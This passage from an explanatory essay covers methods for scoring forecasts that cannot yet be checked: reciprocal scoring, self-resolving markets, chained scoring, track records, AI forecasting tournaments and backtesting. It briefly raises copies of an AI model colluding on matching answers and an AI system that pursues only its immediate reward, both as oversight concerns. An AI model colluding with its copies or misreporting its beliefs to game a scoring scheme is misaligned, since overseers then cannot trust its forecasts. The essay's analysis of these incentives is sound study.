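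Nobody can observe the policies' true effects, so Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Both findings match the forecasters' ranking. Two other studies found relatively weak evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters also ranked low. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several studies found little evidence that such orders worked better than other measures. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones. That may be right, but if the definitions are flexible enough to explain away a mismatch so easily, the matches aren't strong evidence that the ranking was accurate.

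In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with a paper by Brauner and colleagues, which he considered the best on the subject. The forecasters' ranking seemed roughly right to him, except for stay-at-home orders. He said even a perfect match wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters might have found the same paper and repeated its results.

### When the other team is wrong or uninformed

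After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Seven of the 19 said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had thought the other team might be biased, and three had thought they might have information the other team lacked.

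Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for matching the other team's forecast, even if she believes it is wrong. If she believes that colds have a 12% chance of halving by 2040 but expects the other team to say 7%, her best answer is 7%. Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with strong records, and that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects. But those records come from questions that have already resolved, and the forecasts for 2021 show that a group with excellent records can forecast far too low even one year ahead.

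One possible remedy is to have forecasters predict what people who disagree would say. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. This makes it harder to ignore an unpopular view, but a forecaster could do well by understanding all four schools without knowing which is right.

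Karger and colleagues recommend dealing with private information by using large teams that share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read an untranslated article, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should take the article into account. With a team of twelve, as in the second study, that chance rises to 28%.

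The calculation depends heavily on each person's chance of finding the article being independent of the others'. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody on the other team reads the language, so none of them will find the article. Otherwise, each has a 20% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that all 50 miss it is now just over 50%. Even if somebody finds it, the median won't move much unless that person convinces the rest of the team. A panel of AI systems that use the same search engine could have the same problem, however large the panel is.

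Private information can disappear even when everyone is honest by nature and nobody is lazy. In the earlier example of the nasal spray, a doctor with a favourable opinion gave it an 80% chance of working and saw a 68% chance that a colleague's opinion was also favourable. If the organiser scores her against that colleague, who will say either 80% or 20%, the forecast she should expect from the colleague is

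0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 60.8%.

She therefore maximizes her expected score by saying 60.8%. If the colleague hedges in the same way, she should say 53.9%, and after another round 51.4%. The only stable answer is 50%, which they both knew before they saw any data. According to Lehmann, schemes that reward agreement can in theory obtain common knowledge at most. Karger and colleagues' model avoids this result because it assumes that forecasters have no shared starting belief. In practice, few people would follow the reasoning all the way to 50%, and someone who also cares about the truth would stop earlier.

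Laziness and collusion have more practical remedies. Karger and colleagues suggest that every forecaster be required to contribute visibly to her team's discussions, and that outside judges rate the rationales. These ratings would have the same problems as scoring rationales with rubrics, but they may be enough to catch people who do nothing. To stop friends on opposite teams from agreeing on a number, they suggest anonymous membership, monitoring and more than two teams. Alexander doubted that this would stop a determined cheater, but pointed out that people can cheat in any tournament. Copies of one AI model would be harder to police, because they can give matching answers without communicating.

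In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend using reciprocal scoring to score forecasts about threats to humanity's survival, and to judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful. They accept that the gains may be modest and extend only one to five years ahead, but argue that even this would save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

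### Markets that settle on their last forecast

The doctor hedged because her colleague knew no more than she did. If the colleague had seen enough data to be certain, the doctor would expect the colleague's forecast to average 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%, which matches her own estimate, so she would have no reason to hedge. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) designs a market around this idea.

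Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states one probability. After each forecast, the organiser makes a random draw that has a small, fixed chance of ending the market. He then uses the last forecast in place of the outcome, and pays most of the earlier forecasters for how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs. If the previous forecast was p, hers was q and the last one was r, her payment is proportional to

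r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose she moves the cold forecast from 7% to 12%. If the last forecaster says 15%, she earns 0.15 × 0.539 − 0.85 × 0.055 = 0.034. If the last forecaster says 7%, she loses 0.014.

The last forecaster is the reference because she has seen every earlier forecast and should know the most. Scoring each forecast against the next one would reward lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence could lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, but it leads her to 49%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing, so he will follow her closely. Her penalty would be about 0.69 if she honestly said 49%, because they would agree on a very uncertain forecast, but only about 0.06 if she falsely said 99%, because they would agree on a confident one.

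Later evidence makes such a lie less useful. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a lie can move a forecaster's expectation of the last forecast from her own belief. If everyone's evidence is as good as the doctors', the limit is 0.94 × 0.8ᵏ, where k is the number of later forecasters who each add independent evidence. It falls below one percentage point when k reaches 21. If each opinion is right only 60% of the time instead of 80%, this takes about 149 forecasters. Honesty can become the best strategy well before then, because a liar also loses money by moving her report away from what she expects the last forecaster to say.

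The final k forecasters have too few people after them for this to work, so the organiser pays them a flat fee. If they knew they were among the final k, they would have no reason to make an effort, and the last forecast would be worthless. The random ending prevents them from knowing. Suppose the organiser sets k at 21 and wants about 100 forecasters to be paid by score. He gives the market a 1 in 121 chance of ending after each forecast, so each forecaster has only a 16% chance of receiving the flat fee.

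Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under several assumptions. All forecasters must be perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, know that the others are too, and start with the same beliefs. Their evidence must be independent given the true answer, and no one's evidence can be too weak or too strong. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew. Most of these assumptions also appear in the proofs for ordinary prediction markets. The results are purely theoretical so far, and Srinivasan and colleagues name experiments as the most important next step.

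A common objection to such a market is that its contracts have no fundamental value. In an ordinary prediction market, a contract might pay a dollar if colds halve, and a trader who thinks the price is absurd can hold the contract until 2040 and collect what it is really worth. In a self-resolving market, the contract pays whatever probability the last forecaster states. If a forecaster moves the price from 7% to 30% for no good reason and everyone after her repeats 30%, she earns 0.24, about seven times as much as the forecaster who moved it to 12% and was proved nearly right. If later forecasters bring it back to 7%, she loses 0.16. Her profit depends on what later forecasters do because no outside event settles the contract.

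Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium. They argue that it has little appeal, because a forecaster who repeats the previous number hasn't improved on it and so earns nothing. This is an advantage over simple schemes that reward matching answers, but it doesn't apply to the first person to move the price.

Scoring everyone against one final reference prevents forecasters from earning unlimited payments by alternating between 0% and 100%. They could do this if the organiser scored each forecaster against the person a fixed, even number of places later, because each would completely reverse the previous forecast and perfectly match her reference. An organiser who has k trusted forecasters can put them at the end of the market. This would give the price a firmer basis, but the price would then depend on their judgment, as in reciprocal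 scoring.

### Scoring this year's forecast against next year's

Next year's forecasters will know things that nobody knows today, so they can also serve as a better-informed reference. In chained scoring, the organiser scores this year's forecast against next year's, next year's against the one after, and so on. The organiser scores only the final forecast against the actual outcome. For a question about 2040, forecasters would get a score every year instead of a single score after fourteen years.

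The idea rests on the martingale property, which is that an ideal forecaster's current probability is her best guess of her later probabilities. If forecasters in 2039 try to predict the outcome, forecasters in 2038 who are scored against the 2039 forecast can do no better than to predict the outcome too, because that is what the 2039 forecast will estimate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to today.

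Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's suggestion for prediction markets on distant questions, such as whether America's GDP will exceed China's in 2100. Few people would tie up money for eighty years, because even doubling it would be a return of less than 1% a year. Instead, traders could bet on the price that a new market on the same question will have in five years. Traders in that market would bet on the price of the next one, and so on until a market opened in 2095 is settled by the actual GDPs.

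Alexander wondered whether this added anything, since a trader in an ordinary market can already sell after five years. He suggested that it could magnify small disagreements. If the price is 50% and a trader knows it should be 52%, buying now would earn her only 4% over five years. Betting instead that the later price will fall between 50% and 55% might double her money. He was unsure how to turn prices for such ranges back into a single probability. He was less worried that the company running the market might disappear before 2095, since traders in each period need it to survive only until the next.

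*Recursive forecasting*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the chain to an AI system. The system forecasts its own answer at the next step, and its developers reward it when that step arrives. *Recursive forecasting* presents this as a way to get useful long-range forecasts from a system that can make them but pursues only its reward in the current training episode.

A chain can't reveal a mistake that everyone keeps making. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in 2031, and no relevant news will arrive before then. Everyone believes the chance is 30%, except for one forecaster who knows that it is 10%. If she says so every year, the squared-error penalties are:

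| Forecast made in | Scored against | Penalty for saying 30% | Penalty for saying 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 forecast | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2027 | 2028 forecast | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 2029 forecast | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 2030 forecast | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2030 | Outcome in 2031 | 0.13 (expected) | 0.09 (expected) |
| Total | | 0.13 | 0.25 |

For four years, the mistaken forecasters have perfect scores. Even after the event resolves, the forecaster who was right can expect a total penalty almost twice as large as theirs. Her expected total would fall to 0.09 if she said 30% through 2029 and switched to 10% in 2030. The chain therefore rewards her for hiding what she knows until the last year. Testing the revisions wouldn't expose the others either, because their forecast never changes.

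The chain penalises mistakes that only one person makes, such as saying 50% when everyone else says 30%. It can also correct a shared mistake, but only if later evidence changes people's minds and they interpret it correctly. Suppose a nasal spray succeeds in a phase 2 trial and everyone overreacts by raising the cold forecast to 60%, when 22% would be right. A forecaster who had anticipated the overreaction would score better against that 60% than one who had judged the medicine correctly.

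The mistake in the table may not be apparent even after the question resolves. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, it would take about 36 independent chains of this kind to show that 10% was a better forecast than 30%.

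## Track records and how far they reach

An overseer can't check a chain of forecasts about 2040 against outside events along the way, but other questions resolve every week. She can judge the system that made the 7% cold forecast by its record on those questions, even if she can't judge the forecast itself.

Using a forecaster's track record to judge an unresolved forecast takes two inferences. The reader first infers from the record, allowing for luck, how skilled the forecaster is at the kind of question that has already resolved. She then assumes that this skill carries over to unresolved questions, which may be of a different kind. Researchers can check the first inference by following the same forecasters for another year, but they would have to wait fourteen years to check whether the skill carries over to fourteen-year questions.

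### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke built a formal version of this idea for engineers and regulators who needed numbers on matters such as reactor safety. His "classical model", from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), asks each expert for three figures on every unknown quantity: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analyst mixes about ten calibration questions, whose answers he knows and the experts don't, in with the real ones.

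For a well-calibrated expert, the truth falls below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares observed over N calibration questions s₁ to s₄. The analyst calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

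which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by bad luck. Here are three invented experts with ten questions each:

| Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

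An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by a score for how narrow her ranges are, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, as in the table, while narrowness scores usually differ much less. An overconfident expert therefore can't make up for her misses by giving narrow ranges.

The weights naturally look good on the questions used to set them. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested them on questions left out one at a time from 14 studies, and found no significant advantage over weighting every expert equally. Defenders of the model replied that this test is biased against the model. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight, and the test then applies that higher weight to that same question.

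Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set experts' weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and informativeness, meaning how narrow the estimates were. They did better because they were about twice as informative, although their calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse.

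These tests use held-out questions of the same kind as the ones that set the weights. A virologist asked about colds in 2040 might get calibration questions about last winter's infection rates in several countries. Her answers would show whether she knows the limits of her knowledge about the present, but they would be much weaker evidence of how well she can judge the next fourteen years of medical research.

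### Skill that lasted from year to year

The best evidence that forecasting skill persists comes from the tournaments run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The winning team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, forecast more than 400 questions over four years. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the team's average Brier scores were 25–70% lower than those of an official control group, rival research teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

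Each year, the project named roughly the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% stayed in the top group from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was about 0.65. If their success had been luck, most would have dropped back the next year.

The 70% probably overstates how much of this was personal skill. If scores follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there. The project put its superforecasters into elite teams, which made them more accurate, so part of their later success came from the teams.

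A correlation of 0.65 also implies that a forecaster who finishes two standard deviations above average one year should expect to finish about 1.3 above average the next. For questions about 2040, the overseer instead needs the correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and accuracy on long-term ones. Nobody has measured that correlation over fourteen years, but if it were 0.2, the same forecaster's expected lead would be only 0.4 standard deviations.

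Skilled forecasters do seem able to predict further ahead than others, at least within a year. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The cold question's horizon is about seventeen times as long as 300 days.

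### Where AI forecasters stand

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now have records close to those of the best human forecasters. The cleanest comparison is FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus hides ten professionals' forecasts from the competing bots so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question that season, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

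On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 0.26 points is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.1% when the other side gave it 50%. By a rough calculation from the p-value, the result is compatible with a true lead of about six points for either side, which is like 53% against 50%. Earlier seasons were less close:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals clearly ahead? |
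|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Choosing the bots well matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08. Single bots also still trail the best individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

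The spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

AI has gone further in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. In the summer of 2025, Metaculus's own entry, a simple bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, placed 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. One man in Texas built the 2026 winner, and he told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours on it.

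However, the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and its rules reward whoever is closest to the truth for longest. This favours a bot that can revise every forecast daily over a person whose job leaves less time for updates. De Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The Cup also covers only about four months.

The third comparison, ForecastBench, is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could not distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in autumn 2026.

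ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that a system could score well by copying those prices. It adds that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a data table. *The Copier Line* compared all 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the prices they had seen and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price.

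ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead on its data questions, but the first ten-year forecasts, made in 2024, won't resolve until 2034. A new system joins the main leaderboard just 50 days after submission, so its first scores there come from questions that resolved within weeks. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks humans still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

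### What is known beyond a few years

There is also little evidence about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser came to this conclusion in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, after looking for forecasts of this kind that somebody had later checked. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple method to compare them with, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

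Tetlock's early studies of experts used probabilities. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. But that was an average over many topics, and some things change slowly enough to be predictable for longer.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) examined expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. The experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than people with general knowledge of world politics, but specialists in borders were not. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

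That last finding suggests that a short-range advantage on a subject can be a sign of a longer-range one, but it rests on little data. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988, so one or two surprises could have changed the result. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the evidence on twenty-five-year forecasts covers only humans.

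### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a larger study, put questions about the near and distant future to the same people. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some questions ran to 2024, and others to 2030, 2050 or 2100.

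Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, an idea borrowed from reciprocal scoring, and gave bonuses for accurate predictions and persuasive rationales.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100:

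| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. People who gave high figures for one threat tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

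Participants argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when they can't soon be embarrassed by an outcome. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

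Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited over a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about these risks.

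The people best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. If reciprocal scoring picks out good forecasters of distant events, this favours the superforecasters' side. But people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose two participants do this, and one puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% and the other at 25%. The first will be much closer to both medians in the table, whoever is right about extinction. Karger and colleagues did find that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

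#### A longer argument between fewer people

To find out whether better discussion would help, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject.

The two sides hardly moved. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubts that another 900 hours would have helped, because he thinks the participants had come to understand one another's arguments (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez). He had hoped that the disagreement came from different expectations about the next few years, which events could then settle. But the best question the participants found that would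 resolve by 2030 could be expected to close only about one point of a gap he put at about 25 points.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The groups were also surprisingly close on the chance of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put it at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. A good record on questions about the speed of AI research wouldn't settle that, since the groups could agree on the speed and still differ about what follows.

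### What the tournament's first outcomes showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The median of all participants' forecasts beat the typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

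On AI, both groups had expected much less progress than occurred, and superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
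| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four events all depended on how fast language models improved, so they were not independent. If they had been, multiplying each group's probabilities, as in the reputation test described earlier, would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The ratio is closer to 3 to 1 if the four events amount to a single surprise.

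The experts' advantage on AI may also have come from a general tendency to expect change. That tendency made their forecasts on green technology worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

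Two mechanical methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so a forecaster could score well by expecting things to go on as before. Such a score is little evidence of how well she would forecast when things do change.

The correlations between near-term accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was significant. Accuracy on near questions therefore didn't show whose distant forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would.

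This is weaker evidence against track records than it may seem, because nearly all the participants were good forecasters, and a correlation is hard to detect among people of similar ability. Members of the public who answered the same questions did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and with only 38 questions, luck would have hidden part of any real relationship.

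Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, and they could still be wrong. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Why skill may not carry over

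Different causes may decide near and distant events. The company's schedule determines whether a nasal spray trial reports its results by March, and a diligent forecaster can find that schedule in the news. Whether colds become half as common by 2040 depends on how well scientists solve problems they have barely started on. The Bridgewater forecaster did poorly without search, which suggests that skill on near questions depends heavily on such news, and there is little of it about 2040.

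Good forecasters have other habits, such as looking for comparable cases and adjusting their confidence to the evidence, that should plausibly help at any time horizon. But skill has already failed to transfer in a simpler case. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully account for what a condition meant. The time horizon wasn't the problem there. If changing the form of a question can reduce accuracy that much, extending the horizon from four months to fourteen years might reduce it more.

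#### When base rates run out

Comparable cases are scarce for the events that matter most. IARPA's questions covered events that their writers thought had a 10–90% chance, because the agency would have learned little about who was skilled from questions about near-certainties. The writer Nassim Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it doesn't deal with extreme events. In reply, Tetlock and his colleagues accepted that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer.

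Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate that when superforecasters set their alarm threshold low enough to catch half of the events that will happen, they also raise false alarms for 16% of the events that won't. Regular forecasters who catch half raise false alarms for 31%. If 30% of the events happen, 57% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct, compared with 41% of the regular forecasters'. If only one event in a thousand happens, these shares fall to about 0.3% and 0.2%, even though the forecasters are just as skilled.

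At such low probabilities, the format of the question can matter more than the forecaster's knowledge. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public about extinction risk, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in how many?") than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because experts had already thought about the numbers and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would be noticeable.

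Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before skill stops helping, because no one has tested it. They add that a government can't prepare for every conceivable disaster. Its choice of which ones to prepare for relies on estimates of their probability, even if no one writes them down, so it would gain from better estimates.

#### One cause behind many questions

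A forecaster's record may also fail to test the one assumption on which most of her distant forecasts depend. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except the chance of a sudden break with past trends, such as AI transforming medical research. One puts it at 0.5% a year and the other at 3%. In any one year, their forecasts for most questions will be nearly identical, and so will their scores. Over fourteen years, though, those chances grow to about 7% and 35%. Ten years without a break would favour the 0.5% forecaster by only 1.3 to 1, even if both had answered thousands of questions in that time.

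AI progress may already be an example of this. Astral Codex Ten writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics.

Some experts there don't see this as a special weakness, because AI capabilities rise together and years of underestimates could amount to one large mistake, the kind even a good forecaster sometimes makes. If so, the errors should eventually shrink back to normal. Others suspect that in AI, the usual method of adjusting slightly from past rates of change does worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from building larger models. If they are right, a record built with the usual method is a poor guide to any forecast that depends on AI, perhaps including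 the one for colds.

Even a track record on the right kind of question may come from a system that has since been changed or replaced. A human superforecaster with a ten-year record is still the same person, but AI systems change. Cassi AI changed how its system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026, and its competitors replace their models as better ones appear. By the time an AI system has a ten-year record, its makers will probably have retired it. An overseer can rely instead on the record of the company or the general method, but she then has to assume that the new version kept what made the old one accurate.

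## Testing AI forecasters on the past

Researchers can give a new AI system a track record without waiting for events by backtesting it, which FutureSearch calls "pastcasting". People can't honestly forecast last year's events because they remember them, but a language model's own knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Researchers can pick a forecast date after that cutoff and ask about events that followed the forecast date. They let the model read only documents published before the forecast date, and can score its answers at once.

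### Replaying the autumn of 2025

FutureSearch has built a series of these tests. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) created the first, *Bench to the Future*, by saving tens of thousands of web pages for each question when they wrote it. An AI system could then search this frozen copy of the web long after the question had resolved. Their results suggested that forecasts made this way were comparable to forecasts made on open questions with the live web. But that edition had only 299 questions, and most leading models' training data now extends past the dates of those questions.

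The second edition, which Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, has 1,417 questions from October 2025, all of which resolved by the end of that year. FutureSearch stored about 10,100 pages for each. An agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own searches, typically reads 5–20 pages in full and gives a probability after five or six minutes. Liptay and colleagues also ran the same models on a ready-made research summary, with no searching allowed:

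| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, ready-made research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

A forecaster who gave every question the overall frequency of Yes as its probability would score about 0.20. Claude's lead seems to come from its research, since Gemini did better when both had the same evidence. Live tournaments can't provide this comparison because, as FutureSearch points out, nobody can rerun last quarter's tournament with a different prompt.

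Repeating a forecast also shows how much it varies by chance. Liptay and colleagues had Claude forecast 200 difficult questions eight times each. On 38% of them, some runs gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% and others didn't. On another 45%, no run did. In those cases the stored pages may have lacked the crucial fact, Claude may have reasoned badly, or something unlikely may have happened.

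### Writing questions without hindsight

Writing a question before anyone knows the answer is the surest way to keep hindsight out of it. Bosse and colleagues automated this for the questions that became the second edition. They started with 2,000 recent news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large companies. One AI agent proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, and another added precise resolution criteria, which produced the 14,073 candidates.

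Other agents then checked each candidate. A question had to get the top rating, "great", for both quality and clarity, and a third agent had to judge it very certain that a machine could later find the answer. A fourth agent forecast each question to catch trivial ones, but so few forecasts fell below 2% or above 98% that the researchers kept those questions. After the checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine of the candidates. When human forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions, they accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

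AI agents also resolved the questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro researched each outcome, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. A human expert who checked 100 of the results found two wrong answers and two questions the system should have annulled. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster who knew every true outcome would still score 0.02, which is more than the gap between Claude and Gemini. The errors should affect all forecasters about equally, though, unless a forecaster tends to make the same mistakes as the system that resolves the questions. Liptay and colleagues later dropped 82 questions, including any they thought might have a wrong answer.

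This method requires somebody to write the questions and save the pages in advance. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) instead build a test for a date that has already passed. Their system searches calendars published before that date for scheduled announcements, and a fixed rule turns each one into a question. One question is whether the UK's growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. The threshold comes from an earlier figure, so the outcome can't influence it. One-off events, such as elections, are harder to handle this way, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 287 questions were written with the outcomes visible.

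### Questions that reveal their own answers

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the system. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it can come from the question itself. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and she already knows the answer. The answer must be yes, because she couldn't yet know that it was no. A backtest also needs questions with known answers, so one run in 2030 could include the question about halving colds by 2040 only if colds had already halved.

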